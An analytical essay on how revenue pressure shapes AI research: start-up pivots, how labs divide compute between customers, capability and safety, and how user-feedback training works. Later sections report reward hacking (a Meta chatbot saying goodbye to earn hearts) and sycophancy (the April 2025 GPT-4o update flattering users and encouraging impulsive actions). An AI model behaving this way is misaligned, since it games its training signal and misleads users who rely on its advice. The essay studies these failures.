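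The drawback of a clear score is that it rewards any pattern that predicts prices, even one with no use elsewhere. A developer who wants a better score therefore has good reason to remove whatever doesn't help predict prices, as Webmind's engineers did when they replaced the AI Engine with a simpler predictor.

Plentiful data can also mislead. Markets generate a huge number of prices but only one history, and a large enough search will find strategies that fit that history by luck. If a trillion virtual traders guessed at random each month whether a share would rise or fall, about 15 would be right for 36 months in a row, because the chance of such a streak is about 1 in 69 billion. Developers can test the winners on data held back from the search, but the test becomes less reliable if they repeat it many times. Nazari, too, warned that markets expose how easily models overfit, or learn the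 accidents of past data, and how rarely they generalize when conditions change.

Real patterns also fade, because other traders who notice them act on them and move the price. A trading company must keep looking for new ones just to maintain its income, which takes up researchers' time.

Sentient's disappointing year was not unusual. An index of hedge funds that use AI gained an average of 10.5 percent a year from 2011 through 2017, but was almost flat in 2018, when Sentient gave up. According to *Can an A.I. hedge fund beat the market?* (Kahn, 2020), the index returned 6.3 percent in 2019 and then trailed the American stock market for most of 2020. There have been exceptions, and a very profitable fund can pay for research on general AI, as the Chinese trading firm behind DeepSeek has done, whether or not its trading skill helps with that research.

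### Character.AI

The start-ups of the early 2020s faced a different problem. Language models were useful for many tasks, so a product could be close to the research, but training a competitive model cost so much that even a popular product might not cover it.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021, after it declined to release a chatbot they had built, and founded Character.AI. Their stated goal was a personalized superintelligence for everyone, and Shazeer spoke openly of building AGI. Their product let people talk to invented characters, many created by other users. The conversations entertained users and gave the company material for improving its models. In March 2023, investors put $150 million into the company at a valuation of $1 billion.

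The turning point for Character.AI came in August 2024, when Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to its models and hired both founders and part of the research team. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $2.7 billion, much of which went to buy out investors. Character.AI said it had needed to train models from scratch when it started, but many pre-trained models had since become available. It said it would now rely more on other companies' models and concentrate on adapting them and on the product. A year later its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told WIRED that the company had given up the founders' aim of building AGI.

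That explanation is partly scientific and partly commercial. If a free model is nearly as good as one that costs tens of millions of dollars to train, an entertainment company has good reason to use the free one. An organization trying to invent AGI would have much less reason to, since it would be giving up the work it existed to do. The company had also just lost the people most able to continue that work, so it is hard to tell how much the deal influenced its judgment about the technology.

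Safety work at Character.AI came to mean protecting its users, especially children. A 14-year-old user in Florida killed himself in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. After its founders had left, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. It also promised to set up and fund an independent nonprofit for research on the safety of AI entertainment. These measures addressed harms from the existing product and had little to do with controlling a future superintelligence.

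Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, about 3 percent of its 2023 valuation. A court still has to approve the sale. The service is due to continue, and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

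### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection, a public benefit corporation, in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection wanted to give everyone a personal AI, and Suleyman tended to avoid the term AGI, so the evidence that it aimed to build AGI is weaker than for Character.AI. But it trained models close to the most capable in the world and planned to make them far larger. It raised about $1.5 billion, mostly in one 2023 round whose investors included Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

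Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot designed to be kind and supportive. In March 2024 the company reported six million monthly users and released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the 70 or so employees left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Britain's competition regulator cleared the deal, partly because Inflection had struggled to attract or keep users for Pi.

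What remained of Inflection turned to customizing models for businesses. Sean White, its new chief executive, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that the company would no longer compete to build next-generation frontier models. Revenue probably explains this change, but it explains less about why the founders left, because Pi earned almost nothing and a company with over a billion dollars in funding had other options. Suleyman may have concluded that no independent start-up could match Microsoft's and Google's spending on compute.

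Inflection joined other developers in making voluntary safety commitments at the White House in 2023. In May 2024, after its founders had left, it also signed the commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, the rules that determine which tests and safeguards a model needs. In 2025 the evaluation group METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks, and Inflection was not among them. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a company that no longer trains frontier models has less need of such a framework, but it does show how a promise can lose its purpose when the people and the training move elsewhere.

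### Adept

Adept had a much clearer AGI aim. David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google, founded it in 2022 with several colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adept described itself as a research and product lab building general intelligence. It planned to do this by training models to use ordinary software as a person does, by clicking, typing and moving between programs. The same models would become a digital assistant for businesses.

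In principle, Adept's product suited its research unusually well, because a better office assistant would also be a more general AI. The company raised about $415 million. In September 2022 it demonstrated a model that could carry out tasks in a web browser, long before such agents became common, but it never had a widely used product.

In June 2024 Luan and much of the team joined Amazon, which also licensed Adept's technology, reportedly for around $330 million. Adept said that continuing to pursue both general intelligence and a business product would have required it to devote a great deal of attention to raising money for its models. It would now work only on the product, using the models it already had. Of the three companies, Adept provides the most direct evidence that the cost of research caused the pivot, because it gave that reason itself.

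Adept presented its design as its main contribution to safety, arguing that an assistant that people directed and corrected was a safer path to general intelligence than a system that acted alone. It published little separate safety research, so there was no large programme to close after its deal with Amazon. The product was still designed for human direction, but decisions about how much independence to give more capable agents moved to Amazon with the researchers.

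### Would the research have survived without the product?

| Company | Founding aim | Product | Cause of the pivot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmind | Human-level AI | Market prediction, then document search and sorting | Little money from the start; the research continued until the company closed | Closed in 2001; research continued unpaid |
| Aidyia | Financial prediction; weak AGI claim | Hedge fund | No real pivot, as trading was the original business | No funds now under management |
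| Sentient | AI for complex decisions; weak AGI claim | Hedge fund and e-commerce software | Need to make money from a costly platform | Fund closed in 2018; company dissolved in 2019 |
| Character.AI | Personalized superintelligence | Chatbot characters | Cost of training, cheaper outside models and loss of founders | Founders to Google; bankrupt in 2026 |
| Inflection | Personal AI; weak AGI claim | Pi, then custom models for businesses | Few users, little revenue and founders' departure | Founders to Microsoft; gave up frontier training |
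| Adept | General intelligence through software use | Business assistant | Cost of raising money for new models | Much of the team to Amazon; kept the product |

Webmind's research continued without the product, but far more slowly. It needed programmers more than computers, and some programmers were willing to work for nothing. Goertzel recounts in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* that much of the successor system eventually became part of OpenCog, where anyone could use and extend it. He pointed to Cyc, a project that had been writing down common-sense knowledge for a computer since 1984, as proof that a company can survive slow progress. But Cyc had not produced a thinking machine either, so its survival doesn't show that its approach was right.

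The later companies did not have this option, because volunteers working in their spare time cannot train a frontier model. All the money Inflection raised would have lasted less than five months at the rate Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, and all the money Adept raised about five weeks. Costs were lower in 2022 and 2023, when these companies were making their plans, but they were already rising quickly. Without a product, Character.AI and Adept would also have found it harder to attract investors.

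The research continued where a much larger company, rather than the start-up's own products, paid for it. Luan went on to lead an Amazon lab that built agents to operate web browsers, which was close to Adept's original plan. In November 2025, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. In exchange for the compute they had lacked, the founders gave up control over which questions to study and when to release the results.

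## How labs divide computing power and staff

Researchers who join a richer company can get access to a large supply of chips, but they still have to ask to use them. At OpenAI, they apply to top executives for computing credits, which are in effect an allowance of chip time. An executive who grants credits usually has to take the chips from another use, because labs order most of their compute years ahead and pay heavily for anything extra.

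Serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same supply of computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning the company can move chips from one job to another. The company can't always do so freely, and it warns investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

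A hypothetical lab has 100,000 chips, of which 50,000 serve customers, 45,000 do capability research and 5,000 do safety research. A popular new feature then needs another 10,000. If the lab takes them from both kinds of research in proportion, each loses a fifth of its chips. The lab could turn customers away instead, but managers would see the lost sales in that month's revenue, whereas nobody can say what a cancelled experiment would have found. A revenue target therefore gives managers a reason to put serving customers, whose value they can measure, ahead of research.

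A lab can also rent its chips to a competitor. In 2026 SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about half of SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI also plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, so its own researchers may still end up with more compute than before.

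### The complaints at OpenAI

The most detailed account of how a lab rations its chips is a February 2026 Financial Times article, carried by The Irish Times, which drew on ten current and former OpenAI employees. Several people close to the company said that OpenAI had often refused computing credits to researchers working outside language models, or had granted them too few to show whether an idea worked. Granting too few credits can also end a project, because some methods only show their value at a large scale.

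The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. A former senior employee said the company was somewhat willing in theory to support other research, but that people doing it felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". OpenAI closed the Sora app a month later, which fits these complaints, though it said it would keep the researchers.

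Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this account. He said foundational research took most of the company's compute and pointed to "hundreds of bottom-up projects exploring long-horizon questions beyond any single product". He also argued that deploying models improves the science by providing faster feedback. But he gave no breakdown of the compute, and hundreds of small projects could together use very little of it. The critics' evidence has a different weakness, because people content with how OpenAI allocated its chips had less reason to talk to a reporter.

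Jerry Tworek, the vice-president who left OpenAI in January 2026 after a stand-off over resources, said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Product priorities may not explain why he lost out. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data, which could be worth a great deal commercially, since a business would presumably pay more for an assistant that got to know its work over several months. And if the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected to Tworek's approach on scientific grounds, as people familiar with the dispute said, a nonprofit lab with limited chips might also have refused the request.

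Someone familiar with OpenAI's research plans told the newspaper that the company was treating language models as an engineering problem and getting "really big gains" from more compute, better algorithms and more data. If so, executives had a scientific reason to concentrate on language models. They also had a competitive reason. In December 2025, Altman had declared a "code red" and put improving ChatGPT ahead of other work.

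Yet some investors care less about who has the best model. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, said that OpenAI's advantage had "shifted from research to user behaviour", because people who already use ChatGPT are unlikely to leave. If executives accept that view, they have little reason to give chips to a project that neither attracts nor keeps users, however good the science. Revenue is therefore a plausible cause of the refusals outside language models, but no internal document linking them to a sales goal has become public.

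### What the spending figures show

OpenAI's spending on research compute grew in the year before these complaints became public. Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, the last spread in the accounts over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion for research compute. Together with training, that makes $5 billion for research and development, or about 74 percent of the total. Assuming three years would raise the share only to 77 percent.

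| Share of compute spending | Research and development | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025, from press reports | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025, from its prospectus | at least 62%, including internal use and free users | at most 38%, paying customers only |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, from its prospectus | at least 73%, including internal use and free users | at most 27%, paying customers only |

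The share of OpenAI's computing budget spent on research fell by about a third in a year, but Epoch AI also estimates that the company's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. If chips were divided the same way as spending, computing power for research grew about 2.7-fold, while computing power for inference grew more than sevenfold. In that case, OpenAI refused some researchers' requests while its supply of research chips was growing, so the refusals probably reflect priorities more than an overall shortage.

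The OpenAI figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch thinks counting these chips might add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total compute. All of the added compute would be for inference, so the 2025 research share would fall from 50 to 40 percent.

Gan calculated from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, while its sales multiplied. This limit fell because each dollar of sales needed much less compute than before. Anthropic also told investors that demand had historically exceeded its capacity and that it was "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic keeps compute for research that customers would pay to use, and so values a unit of research compute above the revenue it would bring in.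 This is good evidence that growing sales don't automatically take compute away from research, at least at a company whose customers are willing to wait.

### Why a large research budget can still serve the product

Most research compute goes to work that outsiders can't classify as commercial or basic research. In 2024 only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute went to the final training runs of models it released. Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two Chinese developers that had to publish their accounts before going public, 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. The rest includes both small experiments to choose settings for the next commercial model and basic research with no product in mind, which the accounts put under the same heading.

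MiniMax is one of the few labs whose training spending can be compared with its sales. Its Hailuo family of video models brought in about a third of the company's 2025 revenue, and Denain and Wu estimate that one Hailuo model took about 40 percent of the company's spending on final training runs. The estimate is rough, ranging from $5 million to $51 million for that model. They also treated Hailuo's commercial importance as a reason to believe the estimate, so it isn't independent evidence that sales influence training.

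A lab whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more computing power, whether or not it has a revenue target. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that researchers need chips to test their ideas. One formula it uses makes progress in AI software proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if AI assistants double the effective amount of labour, progress speeds up by only 46 percent when compute stays the same, but doubles when compute doubles too.

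By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Anthropic has the incentive that Tadepalli describes, but it has also told investors that its business depends on using AI to build better AI. Chen likewise described OpenAI's long-term research as leading towards "an automated researcher". Such research can be long-term and still central to the commercial plan, so the amount a lab does is weak evidence of whether its researchers could pursue a question that no product needed.

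Better disclosure would help only partly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Its example breakdown has separate categories for serving customers, running safeguards, capability research, other research and idle chips, but it would still group an experiment for next month's chatbot with a risky ten-year scientific project.

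### Safety's share and the Superalignment pledge

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company sorted the work using best-effort labels, and one week may not be typical. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the figure doesn't measure its whole safety effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month working out how a model might deceive its testers may use very little compute.

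Safety research can receive a lot of money even when its share of a lab's budget is small. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 73 percent of that and safety took 6 percent of the research portion, safety received about $430 million in three months. That is about as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023, which was $433 million according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But capability research has grown as well, and whether safety research is keeping up depends partly on how fast models become more dangerous. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

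Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated to slow down. This suggests that competition helps determine the current split, though Anthropic did not say how much more it would then give to safety.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. It pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to use over four years. The pledge didn't include compute secured later, although many people remembered it as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

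Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge and set aside 20 of them. If its total grows fourfold a year, those 20 units make up 5 percent of the total after one year (400 units) and 1.25 percent after two (1,600 units).

OpenAI's actual growth was close to this. Epoch estimates that it had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600, which is 5.3 percent of the 2024 total and 1.2 percent of the 2025 total. The base might have been larger, since "secured" compute can include chips ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its compute as the total grew, the team would have had the equivalent of about 350,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as much.

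The team reportedly didn't receive even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its allocation never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published what the team used, so outsiders can't check the figure. Leike resigned that month and wrote on X, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute." Goldman reported that he also said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

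Leike's remark is inside testimony about the company's general priorities, but he didn't connect any particular refusal to a sales goal. Capability researchers wanted the same chips and might have won them even at a lab with no customers. There was also a personal dispute. Sutskever, the team's most senior supporter, had joined the board members who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he lost much of his influence when Altman returned within days. Revenue may have contributed to the broken pledge, but the evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from these other causes.

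### Disbanded teams

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Goldman that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was among those who left. Over the same months, the company hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a head of strategic initiatives.

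Kokotajlo couldn't speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Someone who believed that might resign even from a well-funded team. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It set up a safety and security committee and later added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor whose work focuses on AI security, to its board. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the worry about AGI was overblown. An executive who agreed with them could have cut AGI safety work on scientific grounds.

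OpenAI has broken up other teams since then. Miles Brundage left in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. The company also dispersed the AGI Readiness team he had led, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams. OpenAI described this as routine reorganization, which may well be true for such a small group.

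Breaking up a safety team can affect its research even if everyone stays. The leader of a dedicated team can request chips for it and complain if executives refuse, as Leike did. Safety researchers spread across product teams have to ask managers who are also responsible for release dates and usage, but they may have more influence over the models that people use. Nobody has published the staff and compute figures from before and after a reorganization that would show which effect is larger.

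Individual departures are a poor guide to how a lab divides its resources. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on model policy, left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told the Financial Times that her mission of protecting the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT was "impossible". The economist Tom Cunningham had left over the independence of his team's research. Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research team, who resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to *One week in AI safety* (2026).

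### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

To spend more compute on safety, a lab would have to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to compare these two options. In the model, a regulator divides one lab's compute to minimize the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator may not cut services to customers by more than a set amount or delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months.

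The lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of the AI on the way. These timings and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as judgments rather than estimates.

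The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share slows it by about 29 percent. The finish moves back by only 4.1 months because the lab keeps adding chips. At the starting safety share of 5 percent, half of the learning about safety happens without dedicated compute, for example from studying models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A safety share *s* multiplies the starting rate of learning by ½ + ½√(*s*/5%), so doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth.

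As the lab learns more about safety, all later danger falls in proportion. Part of that danger grows every month that a model of a given ability exists, because the model has more chances to escape control and people have more chances to misuse it. The rest comes from each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models.

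If a lab takes chips from customers, they lose services immediately, but nothing is delayed. If it takes chips from capability research instead, current services are unaffected, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will free up when it finishes. Which choice is worse for customers depends mostly on how many of those freed chips could serve them.

Gan compares the two sources at an allocation where safety already has 14.8 percent of compute and customers have 35.2 percent. The losses below are in the model's units of customer service, and danger is totaled over the 18 months or longer.

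| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Cost to customers | Danger removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the released chips | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking a percentage point of computing power from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking one from customers, but it also delays the end of the research, when its chips would be released. If customers could use all of those chips, they would lose so much from the delay that it would be better to take the computing power from them now. If they could use none, capability research should give up some of its share too. The answer changes when customers would receive 63.5 percent of all computing power after the research ends.

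In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months. With a constant split, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early reduces it to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, using more of it early reduces the risk to 14 percent.

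The division of compute at real labs can reverse the result. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, each point taken from it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of extra safety compute, whatever customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of compute went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. The figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent, just below the threshold. The conclusion is weakened because the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and safety research, and the share for capability research alone could be below 64 percent.

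The result also depends on how quickly the value of extra compute to customers falls. Gan assumes that the total value grows with the square root of the compute they receive. If the gains shrink much faster than that, capability research should be profitable even where customers could use every released chip, and if the gains shrink more slowly, serving customers should be profitable even where they could use none of those chips. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services suggest that the gains shrink faster, but customers may respond differently over several years.

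Several of the model's other assumptions are hard to defend as descriptions of the present. One is that danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. If danger continues, the choice between the two sources hardly changes, but in one such case the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent even with the extra safety compute. Another assumption is that an auditor can tell safety research from capability research. Some safety work also makes AI models more capable, which changes the timetable and the cost to customers.

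For a lab with revenue targets, the model's most important omissions are prices and the lab's own interests. The model represents rivals only through the 12-month limit. A real lab that took chips from customers would lose sales it needs to pay for its compute, and one that took them from capability research would risk falling behind. It therefore has commercial reasons not to move chips from either of these larger shares to the smallest one.

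However, slowing capability research needn't reduce sales at first. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a lab that cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. Safety and other non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. A lab with more demand than it can meet would probably earn more in the months after such a change. But it would give up the better models it expected to sell later, and that loss would be much larger if competitors didn't slow down too.

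## How chatbot usage figures shape what models are trained to do

A lab that uses more of its chips to serve customers also learns more about what customers like. It can see which answers customers rate highly, which of two answers they choose, and whether they come back the next day. If the lab trains its models on that information, the product's popularity affects the research directly, even if the lab doesn't reassign any chips or researchers.

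### A method from safety research

The technique that makes this possible began partly as safety research. Reinforcement learning depends on rewards, which designers traditionally had to define with a formula. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI warned that "getting the complex goal a bit wrong" could lead to dangerous behaviour. It had worked with DeepMind's safety team on a way for people to show a system what they wanted instead of writing a formula.

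Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. A program called the reward model learned to score clips so that the scores predicted people's choices. If two clips have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*), so a one-point lead gives a 73 percent chance. The system then practised using scores from the reward model, which could score far more attempts than people had time to watch. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

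Christiano and Leike also helped write the 2022 paper that used this method to make language models follow instructions, and OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT the same way. At that stage, the judges were mostly paid raters working from written guidelines. Once ChatGPT had millions of users, OpenAI could ask them for judgments too, at almost no cost. There is a reasonable argument for this, because raters following a lab's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

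### How ratings become rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight on each signal matters a great deal because a model can gain on a heavily weighted signal while losing on the others.

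OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving promising versions to a small number of users. It compares the versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the product. It releases one version to everyone and uses their reactions in the next round.

OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, but Meta has published an experiment on the effect of changing such weights. Meta began as a social network rather than an AGI lab, but its chatbot works in much the same way. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users would give a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

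| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version trained with the heaviest weight on hearts began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Users also seldom give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model tended to penalize them. The safety scores of both versions trained on hearts fell, despite the separate reward for safety.

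Meta was interested in hearts partly because they predicted whether people would keep using the chatbot. Among new users, a 10-point rise in the share of hearts in their first-day feedback was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. Han and colleagues suggested that a lab could also use next-day return visits as a signal, though they found long-term retention harder to model. The goodbyes presumably didn't help Meta's business, so a bad proxy can hurt the company as well as the user.

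Live tests can mislead because users change their behaviour to suit the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a model can improve its results by leading people to ask for things it already does well. For instance, if users found a new version pleasant to chat with but poor at contracts, they might chat with it more and bring it fewer contracts, which would raise its average rating without any answer getting better. Live tests can also underrate a better model, since people may need time to discover what it can do.

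### When the more popular answer is worse

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

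In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to justify their conduct or to criticize it. Those who got the flattering chatbot were 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship than those who got the critical one. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), they also rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. The critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so part of the difference may reflect dislike of harshness rather than enjoyment of flattery.

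Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were right to skip their sister's wedding after an argument. The table below shows scores for a candid answer and a flattering one. The 13 and 10 percent gaps come from the live experiment, and the other numbers are invented. The benefit score represents how a good adviser would rate the answer a month later.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
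| Users who return the next day, out of 100 | 50 | 56.5 |
| Benefit to the user, out of 100 | 70 | 63 |
| Reward with 20% weight on returns, 80% on benefit | 66.0 | 61.7 |
| Reward with 60% weight on returns, 40% on benefit | 58.0 | 59.1 |

The flattering answer scores higher once return visits get more than about 52 percent of the weight. The lab's position is harder in practice because it can count return visits by the next morning but rarely learns whether a user reconciled with their sister. In an A/B test that measured only return visits, the flattering answer would score higher every time.

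Return visits are still of some use as a measure. A programmer who goes back to a coding assistant has probably found that its code works. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended tracking return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The measure is least reliable for personal advice, where users often can't tell whether an answer was good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

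On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that it flattered them absurdly. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

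The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company had already been using other signals from users. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had learned from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these comparisons improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

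The new version generally did well on the standard sets of questions OpenAI used to test it before release, including those about behaviour. In the A/B test, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already written in its rules for its models that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune pointed out, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

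Accounts of the warnings differ. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the concern never reached the formal review. In either case, OpenAI's managers chose the favourable user data over the testers' unease, a decision OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

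OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday. But the March version it restored was also too flattering. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

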